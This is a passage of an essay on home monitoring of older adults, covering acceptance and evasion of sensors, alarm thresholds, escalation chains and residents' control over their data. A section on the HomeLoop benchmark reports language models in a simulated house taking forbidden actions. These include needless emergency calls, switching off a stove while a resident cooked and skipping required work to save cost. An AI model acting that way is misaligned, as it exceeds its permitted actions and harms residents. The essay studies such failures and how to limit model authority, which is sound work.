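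That suspicion is reasonable, since a resident who does not know how to read a picture cannot judge what it reveals. AI sketches might avoid this problem because anyone can recognise a drawing of a woman in a kitchen. However, they could mislead in the same way as the written reports. A drawing has to show the woman doing something, so if the sensors registered only movement near the stove, the software has to pick an activity, such as cooking, cleaning or looking for her glasses. It is much harder to show in a drawing than in a sentence that the activity is only probable.

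The researchers used the floor plan as a compromise and left out the bathroom furniture so that relatives could not tell what the person was doing there. Three of the five still worked out that she was using the toilet, and one participant could tell toilet visits from showers by how long she spent in the bathroom.

The scores also depended on what the video showed. Older adults were entirely comfortable with sharing a video of a fall, but entirely uncomfortable with sharing one of someone on the toilet. One woman said that with a camera at home she would have to be dressed at all times, because "I don't want my daughter to see me naked." A system that shares only certain events might therefore suit some people better than one that blurs everything. But it would have to recognise those events reliably, because a false alarm could send the daughter a video of her mother undressed.

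In the same project, 27 people, including these ten, rated 14 everyday activities. Older adults rated how private each activity was, and relatives rated how important it was to know about. The two groups largely agreed on falls, meals and medication, which relatives wanted to know about and older adults were fairly willing to share. Neither group cared much about television. Showers caused the most difficulty, because relatives considered them important to know about and older adults considered them private.

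One relative gave both showers and toilet visits the highest score for importance. In her interview, she said she did not care what the older person did in the bathroom and worried only about a slip on the wet floor. Her score could have led a designer to report every shower, though hearing about a fall would have been enough for her. The relatives who later asked Li's team for "as much as possible" may also have wanted less than they asked for, since they were looking at a full page about a stranger and nobody had asked them what they would do with each sentence.

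## Why people accepted or evaded these monitors

The mother in the daily-report trial removed ten sentences from the reports in three months, while almost every tenant who was offered QuietCare refused it. The two systems sensed different things, but they also differed in who chose them, who heard about a problem and what happened next. The table compares six cases on these points. It leaves out the Japanese depth camera, because that study measured accuracy, not residents' opinions, and the English telecare trials, because each home had a different mix of devices.

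| Case | Who chose it | What it sensed | Who was told | What a false alarm led to | What the resident could switch off | How people evaded it | How they described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call alarms, Cambridge | Resident, or the housing provider where it was built in | A press or a pull | Call centre, warden or care staff | Not reported | Could take off a pendant or leave it unpressed | Did not wear it or did not press it | Something for later, or a route to hospital |
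| QuietCare, American senior housing | Resident, urged by social workers | Movement at doors and refrigerator, temperature | Telecare centre, then family, sometimes an ambulance | Calls to children at night or at work; one broken door | Nothing, short of having it removed | Refused it, hurried, avoided a recliner, moved along the floor | A bother to their children |
| Cameras, South Australia | Government; resident or guardian for bedrooms | Video and sound | Monitoring centre, then care staff | A carer coming to look | Bedroom devices | No agreement to bedroom devices for 16 of 57 | Mostly unconcerned; some liked the attention |
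| Low-cost smart home, north-western United States | Resident, as a volunteer | Movement, temperature, humidity, light | Resident, then a chosen relative or friend, then health workers | A message or phone call in office hours | No switch reported; could leave the study | 14 withdrew before installation; many ignored messages | Company for some, a source of stress for others |
| ORCATECH, Oregon | Resident, as a volunteer | Movement, doors, walking speed, computer use | Researchers | A check by research staff | No switch reported; could leave the study | 17 of 265 withdrew, some because of poor health | Acceptable, though most had privacy concerns |
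| Daily reports, one family | Mother and son, as volunteers | Movement, doors, appliances, steps, heart rate | Mother, then son | No alarms; mistakes appeared in the report | Any sentence or a whole report | Removed ten sentences | Usually fine to share, but unfair to how active she was |

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference led people to accept or evade a monitor. Even the closest pair, QuietCare and the low-cost smart home, differed in more than their alerts. The smart home also came with a nurse and with health workers who spoke residents' languages, and either could be why people kept it.

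Most of the cases are also small, and one covers a single family. With six cases and about as many explanations, some explanations will fit by chance, so a case that contradicts an explanation is more informative than one that agrees with it.

### The kind of sensor

If people mainly object to being seen, we would expect them to refuse cameras and tolerate motion sensors. Berridge and Wetle's interviews with women who received home-delivered meals support this. Of the ten mothers whose adult children also took part, six were open to location tracking, now or in the future, three to activity sensors, and only one to a web camera. But these women were judging descriptions of devices they had never used.

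Actual use did not follow the same order. Nearly everyone refused QuietCare, which had no camera, whereas most of the South Australian residents or their guardians agreed to cameras in bedrooms. ORCATECH used sensors much like QuietCare's, and people kept them for years. People may dislike cameras, but that dislike may explain little about which devices they end up living with.

*Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* (Caine, Šabanović and Carter, 2012) compared how people behaved in front of three different devices. The researchers brought 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community to a house used for research. Each participant named someone who could become their caregiver if they needed one. The researchers then randomly assigned six people to each device: a camera high on the wall, a small stationary robot, or the same robot following the person around the house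 while a researcher steered it.

Participants had to prepare a surprise birthday party for the caregiver while imagining that the caregiver was watching through the device. They phoned a guest, hung up a banner, received a flower delivery and put on a "Happy Birthday" T-shirt. The party gave them something to hide without the researchers having to film anything intimate.

Four of the six people with the wall camera tried to hide what they were doing, compared with one of the six with each of the two robots. Across the three groups, people covered the lens, moved the party to another room, held the flowers behind their backs or spoke vaguely on the phone. The researchers had expected more people to hide things from the robots, because a robot that follows someone around is a constant reminder of being watched.

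Caine and colleagues call the difference between the camera and the two robots combined significant, but their p-value of 0.057 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. It also comes from a one-tailed test, which counts differences in only one direction, in this case the one they had not predicted. A test that counts both directions gives a p-value of about 0.11. If two fewer people had hidden from the camera, most of the difference would have disappeared.

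The experiment also can't separate the effect of cameras from that of motion sensors, because both robots carried a webcam. It compared a camera on a wall with a camera on a robot, and people may have thought the robot had a worse view. One participant said it "wasn't at the right place". Others assumed the caregiver would not be watching then, or said hiding had never occurred to them.

On a questionnaire, people who had been with the wall camera or the stationary robot expected to be much less comfortable having sex in a home with that device. People who had been with the moving robot expected almost no change. Caine and colleagues suggest that this group may have thought they could tell the robot to leave the room. That would make control over the device more important than the presence of a camera, but it is a guess. The answers differed clearly between devices for only one other activity,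 drinking alcohol.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg worked with older adults on designs for social robots that would protect their privacy, but that is a different question from whether people hide from a robot.

### The cost of an alert to the resident and family

People who stopped using a monitor or worked around it often had something to lose when it raised an alert. QuietCare's alerts disturbed residents and their families, while in South Australia the staff bore most of the burden. At ORCATECH, an odd reading had very little effect on participants.

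Call alarms also fit if their drawbacks include what happens after a correct alert. The Cambridge woman who shuffled across her flat for a quarter of an hour wanted to avoid the hospital, and a perfectly accurate alarm would have had the same drawback for her.

When the daily reports began to include changes in her heart rate, the mother in the trial told Li and colleagues that she didn't want to alarm her son. On 11 July she removed a sentence about a spike before he could read it. He found such passages useful and they didn't worry him, but she had had little chance to learn this because the two had recently gone about two weeks without a phone call.

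However, this explanation does not cover most of the refusals. Nearly all the tenants who turned QuietCare down had never had an alert from it, and neither had the 14 people who withdrew from the smart home study before installation. The tenants may have heard about the broken door from neighbours, but the interviews do not establish this. The consequences of an alert better explain why people leave or change their habits than why they refuse at the start.

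### Control over the monitor

Residents with QuietCare could not adjust it and invented their own ways of limiting it. Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 Americans, including 496 people over 64, and most respondents rated all five control options they were asked about as very or extremely important.

But the call alarm gave people more control than any other device in the table, since it did nothing until they pressed it, and they usually did not press it even when they could not get up. Control may therefore affect how people evade monitoring more than how much they evade it. Someone who can avoid an alert by not pressing a button does not need to move along the floor to avoid setting off a sensor.

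ORCATECH's participants stayed for years, although the published accounts describe no switch that let them pause the sensors. This is a problem for the explanation that people accept monitors when they can control them.

People can also call a control important in a survey but rarely use it. The mother could edit what her son received every morning, and she did so on three days out of 90. She said she made more edits when she had more time, so the number of removals partly reflects how busy she was. Before the reports began, she said she appreciated having this control, so it may still have made her willing to take part.

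### Frailty and felt need

Some people refuse a monitor because they do not see themselves as someone who needs one. Fleming and Brayne found that people who had no personal alarm, or did not wear theirs, usually thought they were unlikely to fall, though most of the study's participants fell that year.

Healthy people accepted the sensors in Oregon, though, and a healthy woman accepted the daily reports, perhaps because they had joined a study. A person can agree to help researchers understand ageing without admitting to being frail, whereas frailty is the only reason to wear a pendant on a neck cord. Self-image still seemed to matter to the mother, who complained that the summary in her reports "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing".

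People can know that they are frail and need help, yet want something other than a monitor. The Russian-born tenants who refused QuietCare, for example, wanted help from a person.

In the Cambridge study, some people who could not get up from the floor chose not to press the alarm they were wearing, though they plainly needed help. People in need seem to accept a device only when it offers help they want. This could explain many of the initial refusals of QuietCare, which the burden of an alert does not explain, although the evidence about why people refused comes mainly from their social workers.

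### Culture and trust in the provider

QuietCare is the only case in which researchers compared how different immigrant groups responded (Berridge and colleagues). The groups responded differently, but almost everyone refused the sensors, so culture cannot account for most of the refusals.

Many participants in the smart home study spoke a Chinese language, Korean or Vietnamese, and nearly everyone kept the sensors. The participants were volunteers, but the result still makes it unlikely that Chinese or Korean elders reject sensors as such.

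Trust in the provider had mixed effects. QuietCare's residents spoke very gratefully of their social workers, and some accepted the sensors for their sake. But when an alert came, the person on the phone was a stranger speaking English. In the smart home study, health workers from the residents' own communities handled many of the alerts. Residents' trust in the person who responds may matter more than their trust in the person who recommends the device, but no case in the table varied one without the other.

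### Do older adults trade privacy for independence?

Researchers often describe acceptance of monitoring as a trade. Berridge and Wetle cite a 2011 literature review by Townsend, Knoefel and Goubran, which concluded that older adults will trade privacy for autonomy, meaning the ability to keep living independently. ARIIA's *Privacy and safety*, an Australian summary of research, reports that some people accept surveillance if it lets them stay at home.

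ARIIA also reports that older adults considered a home with surveillance more private than a care home. A woman who accepts sensors to stay out of a care home still gives up some of the privacy she had at home, and she may have been told that she could not go on as before. Her choice shows that she prefers sensors to a care home, but it is poor evidence of how much monitoring she would want if she could also choose an aide, a daily call from a neighbour or nothing at all.

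Families can further limit older adults' choices. Nine of the ten adult children in Berridge and Wetle's study were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." Seven did not think it was important for their mothers to fully understand the device. Three were already considering a camera and said it would not affect their mothers' privacy, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras.

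Berridge and Wetle link this confidence to a paternalistic distinction, described by Neven, between "initial" and "real" resistance. If the family treats a first refusal as only initial resistance, they can keep asking until the older person agrees, and a researcher who arrives afterwards will record an acceptance.

A resident can also put this pressure on herself. One mother at first doubted that Theresa, a fictional woman, would like her children checking her location all the time. Later in the interview she decided that she ought to feel appreciated because her children were so concerned, and added, "Maybe that's the way I should look at it."

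Most of the children had not tried to persuade their mothers, so their confidence is not evidence that they would succeed. Social workers whom the tenants liked and relied on promoted QuietCare for six years, and nearly all the tenants still refused it. The mothers were also discussing hypothetical devices, and a few weeks with a real one might have changed their minds in either direction.

A defender of the trade-off claim could also reply that people nearly always choose from limited options, and that a choice between two unwelcome ones is still a choice. That is true, and someone who would rather have sensors than a care home would be worse off if a housing provider withheld them because her consent was not free enough. The criticism is therefore a weak argument against offering monitoring to people in her position, but a much better one against using their acceptance as proof that older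 people do not mind being monitored.

Berridge and Wetle's second objection applies even when nobody is under pressure. Trading privacy for independence requires the two to be separate goods, but their participants often described privacy as part of independence. Most of the mothers worried that monitoring could expose a romantic relationship. One said a woman's children might think she was crazy for loving someone at her age, or might dislike it if she loved another woman. At the end of the interview, the mother said she was in love herself. For her, keeping a relationship private was part of living her own life, so sensors that revealed it would have reduced the independence they were supposed to protect.

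Trading privacy for the chance to stay at home also assumes that monitoring will keep people there. The ATTILA trial found no clear delay in moves into care among people with dementia who got the fuller telecare package, so a resident who accepts sensors for that reason may lose some privacy and still have to move.

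## When an AI caretaker should raise an alarm, and with whom

People stopped using monitors or worked around them partly because of what happened after an alert. An AI caretaker therefore needs a rule that accounts for the harm of both needless alarms and missed emergencies. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived such a rule for LookOut, an office assistant that used the text of emails to predict whether the user wanted to open the calendar.

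### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the resident needs help, given what the sensors have registered. Let C be the cost of acting when she does not need help, and L the loss from failing to act when she does. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p·L. Acting is better if

p·L > (1 − p)·C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

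If a needless action does a hundredth as much harm as a missed emergency, the caretaker should act once the probability of an emergency exceeds about one percent. If the two do equal harm, it should act only if the probability exceeds 50 percent.

L includes only the harm that acting would prevent. After a fall, this is the harm from extra hours on the floor. L also depends on what the resident wants. For the people in Cambridge who feared hospital more than the floor, an ambulance had a downside even when they needed one, which makes L smaller.

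C should include the chance that a false alarm leads the resident to get rid of the monitor, because she then loses its protection in every later emergency. The table shows how much this matters, using invented values of 1,000 units for the harm of a missed emergency and 500 for the monitor's future protection.

| Action | Immediate cost if needless | Chance that it ends the monitoring | Threshold, immediate cost only | Threshold, with the risk of removal |
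|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the resident by day | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ask the resident at night | 5 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Ring her daughter at night | 50 | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Send someone who has a key | 100 | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| Send a crew that breaks down the door | 500 | 50% | 33% | 43% |

An AI caretaker can ask residents whether they are all right on weak evidence, because an unnecessary question annoys them for only a few seconds. Breaking down a door needs much stronger evidence, since a false alarm leaves the resident with a door to repair, neighbours who saw it happen and a good reason to cancel the service. The risk that a resident will have the system removed doubles the threshold for asking, because even a brief question can be the one that prompts them to do so.

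These thresholds rule out much of what detectors do now. For a woman who falls once a year, only 0.8 percent of the Japanese depth camera's alerts would be real. With the values in the table, such an alert would justify asking her a question by day. It would fall just short of justifying waking her, and far short of justifying a call to her daughter.

### A less sensitive monitor can protect better

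The same trade-off appears over months of use. A monitor helps in an emergency only if it is on, detects the event and brings someone in time:

protection = share of time on × sensitivity × chance of a timely response

Suppose a woman tries two monitors. The first detects nearly everything but raises so many false alarms that she often switches it off and her daughter mutes the alerts. The second misses more events, but she and her daughter put up with it.

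| | Sensitive monitor | Quieter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on | 40% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of a timely response | 60% | 85% |
| Protection | 23% | 54% |

The monitor that raises fewer alarms would bring timely help in more than twice as many emergencies as the other. If the other monitor detected every emergency, the share in which it brought timely help would rise by only one percentage point.

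The formula holds only if emergencies are equally likely whether the monitor is on or off. A resident who takes off a pendant to bathe and at bedtime is less protected than the formula predicts, because people also fall at those times. Switching a sensor off only while friends are visiting loses almost no protection.

The sensitivity of a call alarm depends partly on how likely the resident is to press it. In Cambridge, residents pressed it after only about one in five falls, so even a perfect response to the alarm could not have helped after most of the falls.

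A monitor that raises more alarms is sometimes the better choice. If a resident falls every few days and staff are in the next room, a less sensitive one may often miss falls, while staff can check a false alarm with a short walk.

### A long stay in the bathroom at night

Suppose a woman who lives alone goes into her bathroom at 2:10 a.m. She is usually out within ten minutes, but by 2:35 the sensors have not registered her leaving. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for AI systems that help coordinate care, notes that a motion sensor can show that it detected no movement, but not that a person fell. She may be on the floor, or she may have an upset stomach. Assume p is two percent, which is another invented figure.

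1. **2:35, ask.** Two percent is above the night-time threshold for a question. A speaker tells her that she has been in the bathroom for 25 minutes and asks if she needs help. If she says she is fine, the caretaker contacts nobody.
2. **Wait two minutes.** She may need time to answer.
3. **2:37, ask again in another way.** The caretaker turns on a light and rings her phone.
4. **2:40, call the contact she has chosen.** The caretaker tells her daughter what the sensors registered and that she has not answered.
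5. **2:45, send a responder.** If the daughter can't come quickly, a neighbour or a paid responder goes with a key.

Her silence makes an emergency more likely. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 nights like this one are emergencies. If 60 percent of people who need help would not answer, 12 of those 20 nights would be silent. If 10 percent of people who are fine would not answer either, 98 of the other 980 nights would also be silent. Emergencies would then account for 12 of the 110 silent nights, or 11 percent, compared with 2 percent of all nights.

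Silence after the second question is weaker evidence, because whatever kept a healthy woman from hearing the first question may also keep her from hearing the second. Asking in a different way reduces this problem. Suppose silence continues in 80 percent of the remaining emergencies and 30 percent of the harmless cases. That leaves about ten emergencies among 39 silent nights, so p is now 25 percent.

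After the first silence, the probability that the resident needed help was already above seven percent, the threshold for ringing the daughter. Passing that threshold means only that ringing her is better than doing nothing. Asking the resident again first takes two or three minutes, which adds little to a harm that grows over hours, and if the resident answers, the daughter can sleep. If the resident had complained of chest pain before going in, those minutes could matter, and the caretaker should skip the second question.

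QuietCare's telecare centre sometimes called an ambulance when it could not reach the family, but an unanswered call does not make an emergency more likely. If the daughter in this example doesn't pick up, p is still 25 percent, which is enough to send somebody with a key but not enough to break down the door. Breaking it down would be justified if a neighbour knocked and heard groaning.

*老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026) describes a night call in the Chinese city of Wuxi that followed a similar order. At 1:10 one morning in February, a radar unit reported that an older woman had left her bed. An operator saw that nobody was near the device and rang her three times without an answer. At 1:15 the operator rang her family, who went to her home. At 1:26 they reported that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes, and at 1:29 the operator called an ambulance.

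The family took 11 of the 19 minutes, so faster software would hardly have helped. The story is also a selected success. Most people who get up at one in the morning are going to the toilet, and 林 and 乐 do not report how many families got out of bed for a false alarm.

### How long to wait for an answer

Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, used a robot dog in a response chain with much shorter waits. A camera and a microphone monitor for four signs: a sudden drop of the body, prolonged lying down, prolonged eye closure and phrases such as "I fell". When one appears, the robot stops, raises its body, turns on a yellow light and asks, "Are you okay?" The resident can answer aloud or press an OK or a HELP button.

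The system raises the alarm if she has not confirmed that she is safe within 60 seconds. A drop followed by closed eyes shortens the wait to 40 seconds, and a drop followed by lying down shortens it to 20. Later evidence can shorten the wait but never extend it.

Meng and colleagues set the weights for these signs by hand and say the combined score is not a calibrated probability, so a designer could not use it in the threshold rule. The timers worked as intended in 105 automated tests and in 25 trials that one researcher acted out. Neither the tests nor the trials measured how often the robot would raise a false alarm with an older person at home.

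LookOut treated silence in the opposite way. If the user didn't respond, it waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, then apologised and disappeared. That suits a calendar assistant, because a silent user is probably busy. Someone who is silent at home may be busy too, but silence can also be the only sign that they are unconscious.

A professional caregiver who contributed to *Welzijn.AI* (2025), a project on conversational AI for elderly care, imagined a far slower response. In her scenario, a woman who usually shops for an hour comes home after two hours because she sat in front of the stairs, not daring to climb them. The robot asks what happened, and a contact gets a warning only after two to three hours. The longer wait makes sense because people come home late for many harmless reasons, but it would be too long in the bathroom, where a resident who has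 fallen may already be getting cold.

### Deafness, sleep and an empty home

A resident who takes out her hearing aids at night will not hear a question from a speaker, so the caretaker should be set up from the start to use a light or a vibrating pad. It may also fail to understand her reply. *Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations* (Young, Rochon and Mihailidis, 2016) cites research showing that speech recognition makes more errors with older voices, and notes that stroke, hearing loss and stress can change how people speak. The caretaker should therefore treat a groan or an unclear word as an answer that needs a person's attention, not as silence or a "yes".

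Checking on a sleeping resident causes a different problem, because the question can wake someone who was fine. Meng and colleagues expect that dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa could start their robot's 60-second check. If the resident wakes and says "okay", the robot won't ask again during the same rest. If she sleeps on, it raises the alarm, and she has to say "reset" twice within ten seconds to end it because the prototype has no reset button.

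The threshold rule suggests that the caretaker should not ask during an ordinary nap. If one nap in 10,000 is a collapse, p is 0.01 percent, well below even the daytime threshold for a question. The caretaker could wait until the nap is unusually long for that person or until it has other evidence. Waiting would delay help for someone who had collapsed, but it would avoid waking people who were only napping.

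Absence is easier to check, at least in principle. The caretaker can ring the resident's mobile phone before treating a quiet home as a bad sign, and the resident can tell the caretaker when she is going away. In large public programmes in China, absences cause a lot of work when neither happens.

### Door sensors in Hefei and water meters in Guangzhou

In Hefei's Luyang district, a government programme has put door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 older people living alone, most of them 80 or over. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that a community worker gets an alert if the door has not moved for 24 hours. Family members, community workers and local officials form three tiers of response and handle about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per resident every 50 days.

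CCTV News' *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (2026) describes a citywide system that issues a warning after 24 hours without door movement and a more serious one after 48. The city now monitors over 13,100 people. It previously relied on workers looking at residents' curtains, which did not work for people who lived far apart or on high floors.

In June, one woman's door had not moved for more than 48 hours. Community workers rang her several times, got no answer and went to her home at once. They reached her relatives and learned that she was in hospital with a lung problem. The sensor reading was accurate, but she already had help. A message from the hospital or her family would have made the visit unnecessary.

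Guangzhou uses water and electricity data instead. The city's civil affairs bureau, which runs services for older people, works with the water and power companies. Software learns each household's usual consumption and sends an alert if consumption stops for a long time or rises sharply. Staff telephone first, then involve the family or send someone to check. 林 and 乐 describe an alert triggered by two hours of continuous water use in the home of a 76-year-old who lived alone. Staff telephoned and learned that the resident was staying with relatives, who went to the flat and turned off a dripping tap.

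Family visits, hospital stays and holidays also trigger alerts in Guangzhou. The bureau calls these "false risks" and acknowledges that checking them takes up neighbourhood workers' time. It sends the result of each check to the water and power companies so they can improve the software, and combines the checks with routine welfare visits to save money. Residents choose whether to take part, and some have worried about data collection. The bureau has not published how many alerts were false, so it is unclear whether the feedback has helped.

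In Putuo, a district of Shanghai, a similar system raises an alert when a home uses less than ten litres of water in a day. It produced 953 alerts in a recent month, according to CCTV News, mainly because residents were travelling, staying with their children or in hospital.

A smaller scheme in Hong Kong published enough data to estimate p. TVB News' *Sensor devices help the old living alone* (2026) reports that the scheme put door sensors in 104 households and alerted volunteers after 48 hours without movement. The volunteers rang the resident, then visited, asked the neighbours and finally turned to the Housing Department. The Standard's *Smart door sensors offer safety net against lonely deaths* reports that there were 226 alerts and that every resident turned out to be safe. Most had gone into hospital or travelled without telling anyone.

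If none of 226 alerts involved someone in danger at home, the true share of such alerts is probably below about 1.3 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. That limit is somewhat too low because some households must have had several alerts. A risk of that size easily justifies phoning the resident, but not breaking down the door. Residents who did not answer the phone were presumably more likely to be in trouble, though the organisers do not report how many there were.

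None of these systems is fast enough for a fall. In Hefei, someone who falls an hour after closing her front door could lie there for 23 hours before the first alert. 林 and 乐 quote Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, who considers monitoring through daily consumption the least intrusive kind but warns that it may bring help too late for a heart attack or stroke. Such monitoring is still worthwhile because it can keep a person from lying undiscovered for days. Radar responds sooner. CCTV News reports that in one Nanjing community with radar in 87 homes, a worker took minutes to reach a resident who had fallen in the bathroom.

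### Choosing whom to call

The best first contact is often the person who can get there, who may not be the closest relative. A daughter two hours away can decide what to do, but she may need a neighbour with a key to find out what happened. The resident may also prefer that the neighbour be called at three in the morning. QuietCare's users might have had the same preference, but nobody asked them about it.

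Hefei sends each alert to the children and the community worker at the same time. If each contact has a 60 percent chance of responding, independently of the other, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will. But every false alarm then disturbs two people. Calling them one after the other gives the same chance of a response and disturbs fewer people, but it can take a few minutes longer. That delay seems acceptable when the bathroom has gone quiet, but a smoke alarm justifies calling everyone at once if the person at home doesn't answer.

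The caretaker does not need to contact anyone at night about slow changes. If a resident has been sleeping badly for two weeks, it can mention this to her in the morning without alerting her son. If the sensors suggest that someone is mistreating her, the alert must not go to that person. The South Australian pilot ran into this problem when it sent violence alerts to the home's own staff.

### When the resident says no to an ambulance

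Suppose the woman in the bathroom answers that she has fallen, is not hurt and does not want an ambulance. A caretaker that can talk to her can take that into account, unlike a button or a motion sensor, and should ask what she does want. In recordings of real calls to an alarm centre in Toronto, Young and colleagues found that older callers in medium-risk situations mainly asked for someone other than the emergency medical services. The researchers also suggest that "ambulance" and "paramedic" may mean different things to different callers.

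The caretaker could offer to ring the neighbour, or to give her ten minutes to get up and then ask again. Many of the people in Cambridge would probably have accepted that. The offer would also help the caretaker tell someone who is making her way to an armchair from someone who is stuck.

A resident's refusal of help should normally settle the matter, because she has to live with the consequences. Her refusal should carry less weight if she is confused, if her speech has changed or if she stops answering. A calm reply does not prove that she understands her situation. One woman in Cambridge believed she had set off her alarm when she had not. The resident can decide in advance what the caretaker should do in such cases, for example ring her sister if she refuses help but can't say where she is. If she has advanced dementia, a "no" shows how she feels about being helped but may not show whether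 she is safe, so a person should go and look.

### What a conversation adds

The main advantage of a conversational caretaker is that it can ask the resident first, because a quick question can prevent a disruptive false alarm. Alarm centres have long done this by telephone, but Hamill, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems*, point out that residents can find it intrusive to be connected to a live operator after a false alarm. An automated voice lets them cancel the alarm before they have to speak to a stranger. It could also speak the resident's own language from the start, which QuietCare's operators did not, though Meng and colleagues' robot understands only English.

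The caretaker can also explain itself, and people want it to. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on a 20-week trial in which a smart speaker reminded seven people with mild cognitive impairment, each with a care partner, to take their medication. About 38 percent of users' interactions arose from misunderstandings. People repeated themselves, told the speaker about changes to their routine, and asked things like "Are you sure I have not taken it?" The speaker predated language models and could not answer.

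A language model would answer fluently even if it had no evidence about the pill, and a confident guess could lead her to miss a dose or take two. Without evidence, the safe reply is that it does not know and that she should check the pillbox. Telling her "everything looks normal" is also risky, since a participant in the low-cost smart home study took even the absence of an alert as a sign that all was well. The caretaker should report only what it has observed, for example that she has moved around the kitchen this morning, and let her judge her own health.

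The other risk is asking the resident too many questions. A caretaker that checks on every nap and every long bath makes her account for her habits all day, even if it never tells anyone. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends short prompts, clear phrases for confirming an answer and a limit on unnecessary questions. Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing a language-model assistant called Robin in an assisted living community. It checks in twice a day at times the residents choose, so they at least know when to expect it. The trial is still early and has no results yet.

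### Whether a language model should make the decision

A caretaker can use a language model to talk to the resident without letting the model decide whom to call. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models on that decision. Each model controlled a robot and the connected devices in a simulated house and attempted each of 20 tasks twice. It had to work out, for example, whether a smoke alarm came from a burning pan, a resident cooking dinner or a faulty sensor.

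The best model, Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each run. Across all six models, 42 failed attempts included an action that the task forbade, such as calling the emergency services for a false alarm, and 16 omitted an action that the task required. With falls, however, the models did better when the alarm was false. They responded correctly in nine of 12 attempts when a watch reported a fall but the resident was only asleep, and in five of 12 when she had really fallen.

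Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. Astra handled every fall alert correctly. A family concerned about privacy might choose one of the two models that could run inside the home without sending data to a company. The better of these, Gemma, made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made across all its tests in the main house.

Three models usually switched off the stove or the water within a second of an alarm, and in 39 of 40 cases they had not looked at a camera first. Acting without looking can be reasonable when a needless action does little harm and a delay is dangerous. But in one task the pan would not catch fire for 170 seconds, which left plenty of time to look.

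Looking also intrudes on privacy. When the models received labels of objects and postures instead of images, Astra called the emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed, because the labels did not show what she was lying on. Telling the models what each action cost did not help either. Astra passed 10 tasks instead of 12, partly because it saved money by leaving work undone. These comparisons used a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that writing C into a model's instructions is enough to produce sensible decisions.

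Performance in one house was also a poor guide to performance in others. Gemma took no forbidden actions in 40 attempts in the main comparison, but in 15 of 174 attempts in ten other homes it took forbidden actions such as turning off the stove while a resident was cooking.

For now, it is safer to let the model hold the conversation but fix the response chain in advance. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* divides authority this way. The AI may carry out pre-approved, reversible steps, but it needs a named person's approval to share a summary or start a professional review, and it may never diagnose or change medication by itself. Nobody may be awake to approve a call at 2:40 in the morning, so the resident would have to authorise calling her daughter beforehand.

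A fixed chain should also limit how long the model can talk to the resident. Young and colleagues suggest that the system pass the resident to a live operator once the conversation exceeds the average time human operators take on real calls. Without a limit, a woman who has fallen could spend ten minutes answering questions from a machine that does not understand her.

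## What the monitored person should control and who may see the data

In the bathroom example, the caretaker can ring the daughter at 2:40 only because someone authorised the call beforehand. If the daughter makes such decisions, the caretaker carries out her wishes in her mother's home. The deployments described so far suggest six controls that the resident, rather than a relative, should have, although each reduces safety somewhat.

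| Control | How it would work | Finding behind it | Safety it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of rooms and sensors | The resident approves each sensor separately and can reject one without losing the others | QuietCare's tenants had to take the whole system or nothing | A fall in a room without a sensor goes undetected |
| Pause | A button stops the sensors for a set time and asks for no reason | Schoenfeld and colleagues' participants insisted on an off switch | A fall during the pause may go unnoticed until it ends |
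| Reading reports first | She can cut a sentence or stop a report before it goes out | A mother found accurate sentences that gave her son the wrong idea | Her son may not learn of a symptom |
| Choice of recipients | She decides who gets alerts, who gets reports and at what hours | QuietCare's calls to children led some tenants to leave | The person she chooses may take longer to arrive |
| Record of who looked | She can see who opened what, and when | QuietCare staff hid from residents why they had come to the door | Very little, though relatives may check less often |
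| Easy removal | One request switches everything off the same day | One tenant had to beg the social worker who had promoted the system | All of the protection, perhaps after a single bad night |

A careless design can undo these controls. A pause gives a woman little privacy if her son's report shows that she stopped the sensors from eight to ten on Friday evening. The report should leave pauses out, but then he may take an evening with nothing reported as a sign that she is well. The family could agree at the start that the sensors may be off for a few hours on any day and that he won't be told which hours.

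Recipients also need different amounts of information. A neighbour with a key has to know that the resident isn't answering, but not how long she has been in the bathroom. Berridge also lists the risk that insurers could use data about risky habits to raise premiums or refuse coverage. Insurers should therefore get no data unless the resident herself adds them as recipients.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend visible indicators of what a system is sensing and who can access the data. A light on the device can show what it is sensing, but not that the resident's son read last night's record this morning. Berridge counts it as an intrusion when relatives know more about a person than she realises. A resident also cannot correct a false impression if she doesn't know that anyone has it. She should be able to see a log of everyone who has viewed her data, including the company's staff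 and any outside company whose language model processes it.

### Mothers and their adult children

In separate interviews, the ten mothers in Berridge and Wetle's study were less open to each kind of monitoring than their adult children were.

| Technology | Mothers open to it, now or later | Children open to it for their mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
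| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

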